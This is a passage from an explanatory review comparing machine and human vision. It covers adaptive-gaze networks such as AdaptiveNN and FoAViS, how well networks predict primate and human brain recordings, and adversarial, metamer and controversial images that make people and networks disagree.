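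Wang, Yue and colleagues built a system called AdaptiveNN on this principle (*Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, 2025). It might, for example, have to read a speed limit from a street photograph.

1. It starts with a coarse glance. A network processes a shrunken copy of the whole photograph and produces an internal state, a set of numbers that summarises what the system has found so far. This may be enough to suggest where a sign is, but not to read it.
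2. A "value network" uses this state to estimate how much further looking would improve the answer. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, the system stops and answers.
3. Otherwise, a "policy network" turns the state into a probability for each possible location, and the system draws its next fixation from these probabilities.
4. A larger network processes a small square patch at that location in full detail. The system combines the result with the old state to form a new one, *s*ₜ = Ψ(*s*ₜ₋₁, *f*(*l*ₜ)), where *l*ₜ is the patch, *f* is the network that processes it and Ψ is the rule for combining the two. It then returns to step 2.

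Training minimises the average error of the system's answers:

*L*(θ) = E[ ℓ(*y*, *q*(θ, *X*, *l*₁, …, *l*ₜ)) ].

Here θ is the system's weights, *X* is the image, *y* is the correct answer, *q* is the system's answer after *t* fixations, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. E averages over the training images, the fixations the policy might choose, and different values of *t*, so the system has to answer well after both few and many fixations.

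Ordinary training can't directly improve the choice of location, because that choice is a random draw. Wang and colleagues proved that the gradient of *L*, which engineers use to adjust the weights, splits into two parts. The first is the usual adjustment for processing images better. The second is a form of reinforcement learning that makes a location more likely to be chosen if looking there reduced the error, so nobody has to label the right places to look.

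In practice, the credit for each fixation is the sum of the reductions in error from that fixation onward, with later reductions counting for less. Suppose the error is 2.0 after the glance, 1.2 after the first fixation and 1.1 after the second, and that each further step halves the credit. Leaving out a weighting factor, the first fixation gets 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85 and the second gets 0.1. The value network learns to predict these credits. With a threshold of 0.2, the system would make the first fixation and then stop. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce computation, or lower it to improve accuracy, without retraining the system.

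On ImageNet, AdaptiveNN matched the 81.6% accuracy of a standard vision transformer while using 2.86 billion operations per image instead of 15.5 billion. The reduction was smaller with a convolutional network, at 3.6 times, and largest, at 28 times, for recognising speed-limit signs in Swedish road scenes, where the sign fills only a small part of the picture. On that task, AdaptiveNN matched the 90.2% accuracy of the best whole-image network. The reduction in time may be smaller than the reduction in operations, because each fixation has to finish before the next can begin.

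Wang and colleagues also compared AdaptiveNN's fixations with where people look, using photographs that about 60 people had each viewed freely for five seconds. They measured how much of the group's gaze fell inside the patches the system chose. On their scale, random patches score 0 and patches placed where one typical person looked score 1. AdaptiveNN scored slightly above 1, although it had learned only to label ImageNet photographs. It often chose faces, hands and objects that people were using.

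A system can score above 1 without being more human than a person, because any strategy that sticks to the most popular places will match the group better than a person with individual habits. In another test, 39 judges tried to tell AdaptiveNN's behaviour from a person's and were right 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. They spotted random behaviour at least 80% of the time. AdaptiveNN's patterns therefore look human to people, though a different process may produce them.

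Wang and colleagues suggest that people could also learn such habits without inborn preferences for faces or bodies. But the system may have picked up some human preferences from the photographers who took ImageNet's pictures.

### Gaze strategies that emerge in training

For more than a decade, researchers had been building networks that look in glimpses. The Recurrent Model of Visual Attention (RAM) of 2014 already built up a memory over several glimpses and used a learned policy to choose the next one. For each glimpse, it took several crops of different sizes around one point and shrank them to the same size, which kept the centre sharp and the surroundings coarse. RAM and its 2015 successor, DRAM, worked mainly on small problems such as reading digits. When Wang and colleagues tested systems on finding a chosen set among six to ten digits, AdaptiveNN found exactly the right ones about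 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for RAM and DRAM.

*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which a network learned where to place its sampling points. It developed a dense centre and a sparse edge, like the human retina, but only when it could move its gaze and not zoom. This suggests that a fovea is a good solution for any system with few sampling points and no zoom.

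AdaptiveNN has no fovea in this sense, because each of its patches is equally sharp throughout. Hassler and colleagues built FoAViS to be closer to the eye and to study which gaze strategies training would produce. Each glimpse takes 4,096 samples, arranged in 64 directions and 64 rings around the point of gaze. The rings are evenly spaced in

ρ = log √(*x*² + *y*²),

where *x* and *y* are distances from that point. Equal steps in ρ multiply the distance by a constant factor, so the samples are dense near the centre and thin out towards the edge. FoAViS stores what it finds in a map aligned with the image, and uses the map both to answer and to choose its next fixation. It earns credit for a fixation if its error falls at the next step.

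The researchers compared four glimpses at learned locations with four glimpses whose locations were random after the first. They also trained a similar network that saw the whole image at once, sampled evenly, with as many pixels as the four glimpses combined. The last two rows of the table show results for labelling every part of a scene, measured by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

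| Test | Random gaze | Learned gaze | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digit among letters | 90.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| Scene labelling (ADE20K) | 21.8 | 24.3 | 30.7 |
| Scene labelling (COCO-Stuff) | 23.2 | 24.9 | 29.7 |

Learning where to look helped on every test, but it never beat viewing the whole image at uniform resolution with the same number of pixels. This is consistent with AdaptiveNN, which uses less computation because it avoids processing irrelevant areas at high resolution. Selection works best when the answer lies in a small part of the scene, as with a road sign or a single digit, and worst when the task involves everything in view.

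Part of the benefit came from learning to look and to recognise at the same time. A network trained on random glimpses improved its ImageNet accuracy from 63.7% to 66.3% when it used the locations that FoAViS had learned, which was about half of the gain needed to reach 68.5%. The rest required a network that had adapted to the glimpses it selected.

FoAViS developed some human habits that nobody had programmed. After looking at a place in a natural scene, it became less likely to return there, an effect that faded over the next few steps. People do the same, and psychologists call it inhibition of return. FoAViS also adapted to its task, looking in a ring around the centre of ImageNet photographs, where the object usually is, and more widely when it had to label a whole scene.

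FoAViS did not develop some other human habits. People make shorter eye movements, and they tend to follow a long jump to a new area with several short ones inside it. Hassler and colleagues point out that large eye movements take people longer and land less accurately, whereas they have neither drawback for FoAViS. Retraining FoAViS from a different random start also changed where it looked. Given the same earlier fixations, two such versions typically chose next locations at least a fifth of the image's width apart. The task alone therefore doesn't determine a gaze strategy, and a machine could do a job well while looking in different places than a person would.

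### Which limits are worth copying

Machines can select what to look at in broadly the way humans do. AdaptiveNN begins with a coarse overview, looks closely where the task requires it and stops when it has enough information. FoAViS adds something like a fovea. Engineers have less reason to copy the finer details of human gaze, some of which probably reflect the effort of moving eyes.

Fixations also let people check where a system looked. Wang and colleagues trained AdaptiveNN to detect pneumonia using only labels for whether each X-ray showed the disease, and its fixations matched the areas radiologists had marked. Such a record is useful, but as the gorilla experiments make clear, it doesn't prove that the system registered what was there.

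AdaptiveNN's blind spots are harder to accept. If engineers train it only to read speed limits, the training doesn't reward it for looking at a child in the road. The child might appear in the coarse glance, but nothing in the training would make the system look closer or keep looking after it had read the sign. None of Wang and colleagues' 17 benchmarks tests for unexpected objects like this.

Human-like blind spots are also a problem when a human supervises the machine. In a flight simulator that projected flight data onto the windshield, some pilots tried to land without noticing a plane blocking the runway. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. A machine that focused on the same data or answered the same narrow question could easily miss the same thing, so one with different blind spots would be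 more useful.

Shin tested whether a second model could catch what the first left out. GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports on 24 cases and mentioned none of the dangerous findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each report against the original description for omissions and found the missing danger in all 24 cases. On 24 similar cases with no hidden danger, it raised three false alerts. At that rate, a hospital would get about 125 false alerts for every 1,000 harmless cases, which might be enough for staff to start ignoring the alerts.

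This remedy works because the second model receives the full description. The remedy can correct a failure to report, but it can't recover detail that a selective camera never collected. A system like AdaptiveNN would need a separate process that monitors the whole scene for anything unusual, whatever the current task. Peripheral vision partly does this for people, though not well enough to reveal the gorilla. The machine's version would have to be sharper, and it would use some of the computing that selection saves.

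## Comparisons with recordings from the brain

AdaptiveNN's fixations look human to judges, but its internal activity may be nothing like a brain's. To compare a network with a brain, researchers record from neurons while an animal or a person looks at pictures, then test how well the network's activity predicts the recordings. Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. It runs from area V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects and faces.

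### How researchers score a network against neurons

Researchers show the same pictures to the animal and to the network. For each picture, they get one response *y* from each recorded neuron and a long list of numbers *x* from one layer of the network. They then look for weights *w* that turn the network's numbers into the neuron's response. A common method is to make

Σ (*y* − *w*·*x*)² + λ Σ *w*²

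as small as possible. The first term adds up the prediction errors. The second penalises large weights, because a network with more units than there are pictures could otherwise fit any recording, including its noise.

Researchers test the same weights on new pictures. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used 2,560 pictures and recordings from 168 electrodes in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT). They fitted the weights on 90% of the pictures, correlated predictions with recordings for the other 10%, and did this ten times.

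A neuron's response varies each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model couldn't predict it exactly. Researchers use the reliability of the recordings to estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, then divide the model's actual correlation by that limit. If a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.6 and the limit is 0.8, its score is 0.75.

A high score means that a weighted sum of the network's activity contains much of the information in the neurons' responses, but the network may compute this information differently from the brain. Braun and colleagues showed that an invertible matrix can scramble a network's internal patterns without changing its output. The fitted weights can undo this scrambling, so two networks with quite different similarity tables can predict a neuron almost equally well. According to *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*,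 networks of different designs did equally well in each human visual area after training and fitting.

A network can also score well while keeping details that the brain discards, such as the exact height of every brick, because the fitted weights for those details can be close to zero. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a network selects the same details as people do.

### The end of an easy relationship

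In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects contained units that responded to pictures much as IT neurons do. A network trained only to classify objects predicted the neurons' responses better than one trained directly on neural recordings. This suggested that object recognition had shaped the ventral stream, and that engineers would produce better models of the brain just by building better classifiers, as they did for several years.

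Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that gains in accuracy no longer make networks better models of the brain. They first looked at Brain-Score, a public ranking of models against neural and behavioural data. The best scores for predicting IT rose with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 70%, where the best-scoring networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the best scores were lower.

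Brain-Score doesn't always include details of how a model was trained, so Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of networks from a public library. They compared these networks with a second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different places in natural images, which mapped how strongly each neuron responded to each part of a picture. On ImageNet, 111 of the networks were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. As ImageNet accuracy rose, the networks' predictions of neural responses again improved and then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than people on ImageNet, predicted responses in IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

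Below the turning point, neural fit rose with accuracy and with the amount of training data. Above it, differences in size, depth, architecture and training data didn't explain why some networks fitted better than others, so the fall in fit isn't simply a result of the move from convolutional networks to transformers. Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks use visual strategies that brains don't. They also report that these networks rely less on the parts of an image that people consider diagnostic.

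### Studies that find no fall

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, found that more training, larger networks and more suitable images all improved the fit between a computer vision model and human brains. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a model that learns from images without labels, and compared them with brain recordings from two groups. Eight people had fMRI scans, which track brain activity through blood flow. Four others had magnetic recordings (MEG), which show less precisely where activity occurs but far more precisely when.

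For the largest network, the correlation with fMRI, averaged across the brain, was 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards. The correlation reached half its final value in the first 2% of training. A separate comparison of four smaller versions found correlations of 0.096 for a network with 21 million weights and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. The network's early layers best predicted the brain's earliest responses, and its late layers best predicted later ones. During training, the network came to match early visual areas first and areas at the front of the brain last. These frontal areas also expand a great deal between infancy and adulthood.

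Raugel and colleagues also trained three identical networks on 10 million images each. One was trained on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like, but the one trained on everyday photographs was clearly the most brain-like, even in the comparison with V1. Both sides of the convergence debate can cite this result, since some of the resemblance arises from any images and some only from the kind that people see.

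Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and found a plateau. If *C* is the computing used in training, in suitable units, their fitted curves are

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06).

The neural score averages over the areas of the ventral stream and can never exceed 0.48, however much computing goes into training. The behavioural score, which measures how closely a network's confusions between objects match those of people and monkeys, has no such limit, but it rises so slowly that halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computing. The prediction that scale alone will eventually produce perfectly human-like behaviour is therefore of little practical use. Both scores followed the same pattern whether or not the training used labels.

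*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the comparison to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, and the plateau appeared in all of them. Well-known networks such as DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP matched the recordings about equally well, despite large differences in size and training data.

### Models, recordings or scoring?

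Gokce and Schrimpf's IT score and Linsley and colleagues' first test use the same monkey recordings and follow Brain-Score's procedure, so differences in the recordings can't explain why one group found a fall and the other a plateau.

The choice of networks explains part of the difference. Gokce and Schrimpf trained theirs on standard labelled collections, mainly ImageNet. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out networks as accurate as EVA-02, which show the fall most clearly. The 2026 study did include some large networks trained on far more data, and they stayed near the plateau.

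The two groups also drew their trends differently. Curves like those above can rise and level off but can't then fall, so a modest decline among the best classifiers would look like scatter around the plateau. Linsley and colleagues instead followed the highest neural score at each level of accuracy, a method that can show a decline but depends on a small number of networks.

Raugel and colleagues disagree with the others less than they seem to. Using about 50 times as many weights raised their score by only 0.011, which is close to a plateau. Larger networks improved most in high-level areas, including some at the front of the brain, while Linsley and colleagues tested only IT. Raugel and colleagues also did not divide their correlations by the reliability of the recordings, so their low scores partly reflect noisy data.

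The scoring method has a large effect on how brain-like a network seems. In the 2026 study, the biggest improvements came from fitting the weights to more recordings, though changing the kind of mapping also helped in some cases. The table compares two mappings. One uses separate linear weights for each individual, and the other uses a small attention network shared by all individuals, followed by separate linear weights for each. All the scores account for the reliability of the recordings.

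| Recordings | Separate linear weights | Shared attention network |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in monkeys | 0.801 | 0.846 |
| Human fMRI, Natural Scenes Dataset | 0.693 | 0.724 |
| Human fMRI, THINGS | 0.458 | 0.487 |
| Human MEG, THINGS | 0.453 | 0.414 |
| Human EEG, first set | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| Human EEG, second set | 0.447 | 0.434 |

Networks' scores in comparisons with brain recordings range from about 0.25 to 0.85, so a single figure such as "half of the variance" applies only to a particular combination of network, recordings and fitting method. Training one network further on the recordings barely raised its average score, from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

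In all of these studies, larger or more accurate networks are no longer much better at predicting responses in visual cortex. The evidence that predictions get worse is limited to IT in monkeys and to the networks that are best at ImageNet.

### Brains share more with one another

A plateau might mean that networks already share nearly everything that brains have in common. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) measured how much brains have in common in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, using fMRI scans of eight people who had each seen up to 10,000 photographs, most of them several times.

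They first reduced each person's brain activity to a shorter list of numbers that stayed stable when the same photograph reappeared. They then looked for a rotation that would align one person's lists with another's, using no photographs that both people had seen. They grouped each person's responses into clusters and matched clusters between people by comparing the similarities among each person's own clusters. For example, if one person's responses to food resemble their responses to kitchens but not to surfers, the same should be true of the other person. After refining the rotations, they combined them into one shared space for all eight people.

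The test used 515 photographs that all participants had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method identified another person's response to the same photograph 82% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. A rotation preserves the distances between a person's responses, so this is evidence that people's brains arrange photographs in similar ways.

Networks did worse, even though the researchers fitted their weights using known pairs of photographs and brain responses. The best of four networks matched a photograph to the right brain response 51% of the time. When the researchers allowed only a mapping close to a rotation, the best score was 29%. The comparison favours brains in some ways, because the researchers processed everyone's scans with the same procedure and used only the final layer of each network. But a gap this large suggests that networks can still be below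 the human ceiling when their brain scores plateau.

### What networks and brains have in common

One proposal is that networks and visual cortex share a sensitivity to texture. Researchers can test this with software that turns a photograph into a new image with the same mixture of visual features in a scrambled arrangement. A picture of a cat, for example, becomes a jumble of fur, whiskers and eyes.

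People easily tell a picture of a cat from a scrambled version of it. But Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, found that activity in the brain areas that specialise in categories of object distinguished one category from another and did not distinguish the originals from the scrambled versions. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to the scrambling. Loke (2024) reported a matching result for EEG. A network's response to the scrambled version of a picture predicted people's brain activity just as well as its response to the original did.

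An August 2026 preprint, *Shared texture-like representations, not global form...*, extends this argument to the success of networks at predicting brain activity in general. It starts from the observation that getting better at recognizing objects doesn't reliably make a network better at predicting brain activity. A sensitivity to texture shared by networks and the brain would explain this, because a moderately accurate network may already capture the texture information, and what it learns later about whole shapes would add little to its prediction score.

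If so, the score misses something important about human vision. People are very sensitive to how parts fit together, so that information must be somewhere in the brain, perhaps in other areas or in a form that these measurements don't pick up. Some networks also use it, such as DINOv2, which solved many of the visual anagrams in Doshi and colleagues' study by combining distant parts of the image. A brain score that depends mostly on texture would barely reflect that ability.

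The networks and the brain also differ in how earlier input affects them. After people watch steady movement in one direction, a stationary object looks as if it has shifted the opposite way. Yakubovskaya, Kar and colleagues at York University produced this illusion in people and recorded from IT in monkeys. According to *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (Neuroscience News, 2026), the neurons' code for the object's position shifted in the direction that people reported, although the image hadn't moved, while the networks' code stayed at the true position.

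A network that processes each still image separately is almost certain to fail in this way, because it retains nothing of the earlier movement when the object appears. A network with a memory of recent images would be a fairer test. The experiment still exposes a weakness in the usual scores, which come mostly from still pictures. Gokce and colleagues acknowledge that their eight sets of recordings contain no video and that their method largely ignores timing. A network can therefore score well on all eight without having any equivalent of this illusion.

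Timing matters even for a single still picture. Shi, Tsao and colleagues recorded from face-responsive neurons in monkeys' IT and tested whether a model fitted only to non-face objects could predict the cells' responses to faces. The Chen Institute's *Fixed or Flexible?* reports that the cells first use a code suited to detecting a face and then, within roughly 20 milliseconds, switch to one suited to telling faces apart. Tsao had long believed that each of these neurons had a fixed function, like a unit in a network, and said the finding was "still a little hard for me to accept".

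The usual scoring method fits one set of weights to each neuron's average response over a period of time. If the neuron changes its code during that period, the average blends the two codes, and a network could predict the blend without ever switching codes itself. A unit in a standard network can't switch because it produces only one value for each picture. Networks that process a picture in repeated steps could switch, but a good score on averaged responses wouldn't show whether they did.

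### A compact model of one visual area

Researchers can also train a model directly on recordings from neurons, instead of relying on a network trained for another purpose to resemble them. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) did this for V4, a middle stage of the ventral stream whose neurons respond to curves, colours and textures.

An earlier version of the study, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), describes the method. The researchers recorded from three monkeys over 44 sessions, each covering about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures. They chose some of the pictures during the experiments to teach the model as much as possible. They fed each picture through part of ResNet-50, then through a group of smaller networks trained to predict the neurons' responses. This large model explained about 60% of the variance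 that could be explained given the noise in the recordings, compared with 45% for ResNet-50 with ordinary linear weights. Training on neurons now predicts their responses better than training on object recognition alone, the reverse of what Yamins and colleagues found in 2014, though the model still starts from ResNet-50's features.

The large model had 60 million weights, which made it too complicated to understand. A small network trained directly on the recordings explained only 11% of the variance, because there was too little data. The researchers therefore had the large model predict responses to 12 million pictures and trained small networks on those predictions. They then removed filters that contributed little, retrained, and stopped when accuracy began to fall. This gave a separate compact model for each neuron, typically with about 160 filters, and these models explained 55% of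 the variance.

Each compact model has roughly 12,000 weights, about 5,000 times fewer than the large one. (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* puts the reduction at about a thousandfold.) The researchers also greatly compressed models of V1 and IT.

Cowley and colleagues also tested the compact models with new experiments. They searched 500,000 photographs for those that each model predicted would excite its neuron most, and showed them to the monkeys in a later session. The neurons responded about 2.4 times as strongly to these as to random photographs. Images generated to excite the neurons even more worked about equally well, at 2.5 times. The models had learned what excites the neurons, but they overestimated the response to these unnatural images.

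Because the models are small, the researchers could follow a computation from the picture to the response. The models for different neurons begin with similar filters and then combine the results differently. One model detects dots, and its steps give neuroscientists a specific circuit to look for in V4. A good linear fit between a large network and the brain does not explain which steps produce a neuron's response.

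Even so, the compact models are far from a full perceptual model. They simulate just one part of the visual system (Michigan Public, 2026). Each predicts how strongly one neuron in a monkey fires when a still picture appears, and leaves nearly half of the predictable variation unexplained. None of them identifies objects, stores information about the previous picture or selects where to look next. Predicting how a V4 neuron responds to a kettle isn't enough to predict whether someone making tea would notice it. A full model would also have to connect V4 with the areas before and after it, and show how attention and the current task change what each area passes on.

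## Images built to make people and machines disagree

Cowley and colleagues used their compact models to find images that would excite a chosen neuron. Researchers can run a similar search for images on which people and networks disagree, and these images often reveal differences that are not apparent with ordinary photographs.

### What photographs can hide

In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte give the example of a network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with their phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. Each kind of camera leaves faint traces in the picture, and the network could learn to rely on them.

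Suppose a person goes only by the animal's appearance and the network only by the camera's traces.

| Picture | Person's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, phone | pet | pet |
| Lion, professional camera | wild | wild |
| Cat, professional camera | pet | wild |
| Lion, phone | wild | pet |

The person and the network agree on every photograph from the first two rows, no matter how many are tested. Only pictures that break the usual link between animal and camera can show that the person and the network use different cues.

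Real photographs are more varied than this, but even millions of judgments may not be enough to tell networks apart. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among three photographs. They then used one fitted network at a time to simulate human participants, with answers as variable as real people's. They refitted all 20 networks to the simulated answers and checked which one best predicted the answers to new trials. The network that had produced the answers came out best less than 80% of the time. This is partly because fitting makes different networks look more alike, as it does in comparisons with brain recordings.

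### Tiny changes that flip an answer

An adversarial example is an input, usually a slightly altered photograph, designed to make a machine give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, a network labelled a photo of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small to store in a standard image file.

To make an adversarial example, a researcher picks a wrong label and calculates how changing each pixel would affect the probability that the network gives to that label. The researcher then shifts all the pixels slightly in the helpful direction and repeats the process. The goal is an altered image *X*′ that minimises

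−log *P*(wrong label | *X*′),

while no colour value moves more than ε from its original level on a scale of 0 to 255. A shift of two levels is hard to notice, but a standard input image has about 150,000 values to shift. In a simple network that just adds up their effects, shifts that each raised the score for the wrong label by 0.001 would together raise it by about 150.

Changes designed to fool one network often fool others. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes also affect people. They designed changes that fooled ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye. They showed 38 people each picture for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The changes altered each pixel by up to 32 levels, which is visible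 but generally not enough to mislead someone with time to look.

People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same changes added upside down. The flipped changes contain just as much noise, so noise alone can't explain the difference. In another condition, both of the labels people could choose from were wrong. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the target label, "dog" in this case, more often than chance, though the effect was clear only when they answered quickly.

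Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase in errors from brief viewing at 4 to 9 percentage points. That figure seems to come from the same participants, so it isn't an independent replication. But they also ran new experiments with weaker changes and no time limit, each with about 390 people. In one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck". They had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. A general preference for the clearer picture couldn't explain answers that changed with the question.

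When the changes were limited to two levels, people chose the version the alteration favoured 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Across changes of 2 to 16 levels, the human bias averaged about six percentage points. People therefore seem to pick up some of the same faint cues as networks but give them much less weight.

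The evidence is more mixed for adversarial images that look bizarre, such as patterns resembling television static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict the machine's label. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the researchers controlled which images and answers people had to choose from. The paper suggests that people had been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Predicting a machine's label is also a different task from seeing the labelled object in the image.

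### Changes that people do notice

Images made using networks that have had *adversarial training* have much larger effects on people. During this training, engineers repeatedly generate adversarial examples and teach the network to give each one its original label. Small changes seldom fool the resulting network, which is called *robust*.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used standard and robust networks to alter photographs of animals. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine categories. Changes designed with a standard network hardly affected their answers. With the strongest changes designed using a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected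 from guessing.

Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because they are well below the usual difference between two photographs. Spread evenly over the image, though, the largest would shift every value by about 8% of the brightness range, roughly ten times the two-level changes that Veerabadran and colleagues used. People also needed about twice as much change as a robust network to be equally disrupted. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a cat to both people and the network, it's debatable whether the network has made a mistake. The experiment shows that people and robust networks are sensitive to many of the same changes.

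*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found a similar contrast in networks that predict activity in brain areas for faces, bodies and scenes. Imperceptible changes to images disrupted the predictions of standard networks, while robust networks captured more of the directions in which the brain's responses vary.

### Images that a network can't tell apart

Two lights made of different wavelengths can look exactly the same colour. Scientists call such pairs metamers, which *MAME* defines as inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created images that are metamers for a network. These images match a photograph only in the information the network keeps, so they help show what it discards.

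To make one, the researchers recorded the activity *f*(*x*₀) that a photograph *x*₀ produced in one layer. They then started with random noise *x* and adjusted its pixels to minimise

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*₀)‖,

which is the difference in activity relative to the size of the original activity. Once this is close to zero, the later layers can't tell the images apart either, because they receive only what that layer passes on. The network therefore gives both images the same label. For the network that relies on camera traces, a metamer of a cat photograph could be pure noise with a phone's traces in it.

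People then sorted the images into 16 categories. If the network had discarded only information that people don't need for this task, people should have recognised the metamers. They recognised most of those made from early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance for the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. All ten standard object-recognition networks showed this pattern, including five trained on larger collections. Results were much the same for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture. People also couldn't understand most of the late-layer metamers from networks that recognise spoken words.

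Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too, so much of the information a network discards seems to be specific to that network. This limits what can be concluded from the evidence for convergence, because two networks may place the same photographs close together and still discard different information. The difference becomes obvious only with images unlike photographs.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. But people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than ordinary photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. A network's score for predicting responses in visual cortex was also a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were.

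The size of the gap depends partly on how researchers look for what a network ignores. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a method that pushes a layer's activity as far as possible from its response to the original image, instead of matching it. For the late layers of standard networks, people recognised the resulting images far better than they recognised metamers. Passing the metamer test also proves little, because a system that kept every pixel unchanged would pass without recognising anything.

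### Setting two networks against each other

A *controversial stimulus* is an image to which two models give confident but conflicting answers. People can't agree with both, so their response always counts against at least one of the models. To find such images, Golan and colleagues gave each candidate a score. If network A should see a 7 and network B a 3, the score is

min { *p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7) },

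where *p*_A(7) is the probability that A gives to a 7 being present. Suppose A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.10 to a 7 and 0.90 to a 3. The score is then 0.90. An ordinary 7 that both networks recognise with a probability of 0.99 scores only 0.01. The researchers started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the score, keeping images that scored at least 0.75.

One study compared nine models of digit recognition with 30 people, using 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. People rated how likely each digit was to be present and could rate all ten at zero. If they had been forced to pick a digit, a lucky guess would have looked the same as recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) deals with the same problem by adding a "Cannot tell" button.

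When the researchers made images that two ordinary classifiers labeled as different digits, people usually saw no digit, so both networks were wrong. A generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like, best predicted people's ratings, but no model predicted them as well as other people's ratings did. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that researchers usually find all their current models to be wrong.

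The choice of images also changed which models seemed most human-like. On ordinary digits alone, the generative model predicted people's ratings worse than the ordinary classifiers. In a second experiment with small photographs, the best model for ordinary pictures ranked fourth of seven once the controversial images were included.

### Robust networks with different categories

If robust networks are sensitive to many of the same changes as people, they might also draw the boundaries between categories in the same places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. Earlier controversial images for pairs of robust networks had often looked meaningless to people, so the researchers used an image generator that produces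 object-like shapes.

For each image, they chose two categories, such as lion and race car, and assigned one to each of two networks. The generator's input consisted of 128 numbers that varied the image and two that set the mix of categories. A search program tried 22 sets of these numbers at a time, favoured the more successful ones and repeated this for up to 500 rounds. It looked for images that minimised

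−log *p*_A(lion) − log *p*_B(race car),

so that network A would confidently answer "lion" and network B "race car". With eight categories and six pairs of networks, the researchers produced 1,008 images.

Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, and ten people judged each image. They chose between the two categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The networks matched their choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other people who saw an image predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people put in the same category.

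The average of about 50% follows from the design, because anyone who agrees with one network in a pair must disagree with the other. The networks' individual scores could have differed, but none of the four did clearly better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a network with human-like categories would have matched people about 86% of the time.

The researchers also tested the images on 17 other robust classifiers that the search had not targeted, which gives a fairer estimate of the general gap. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not reliably agree with people more often.

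The reason is that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training images. For each image *x* with label *y*, engineers adjust the network to reduce

max ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with no value in δ larger than ε,

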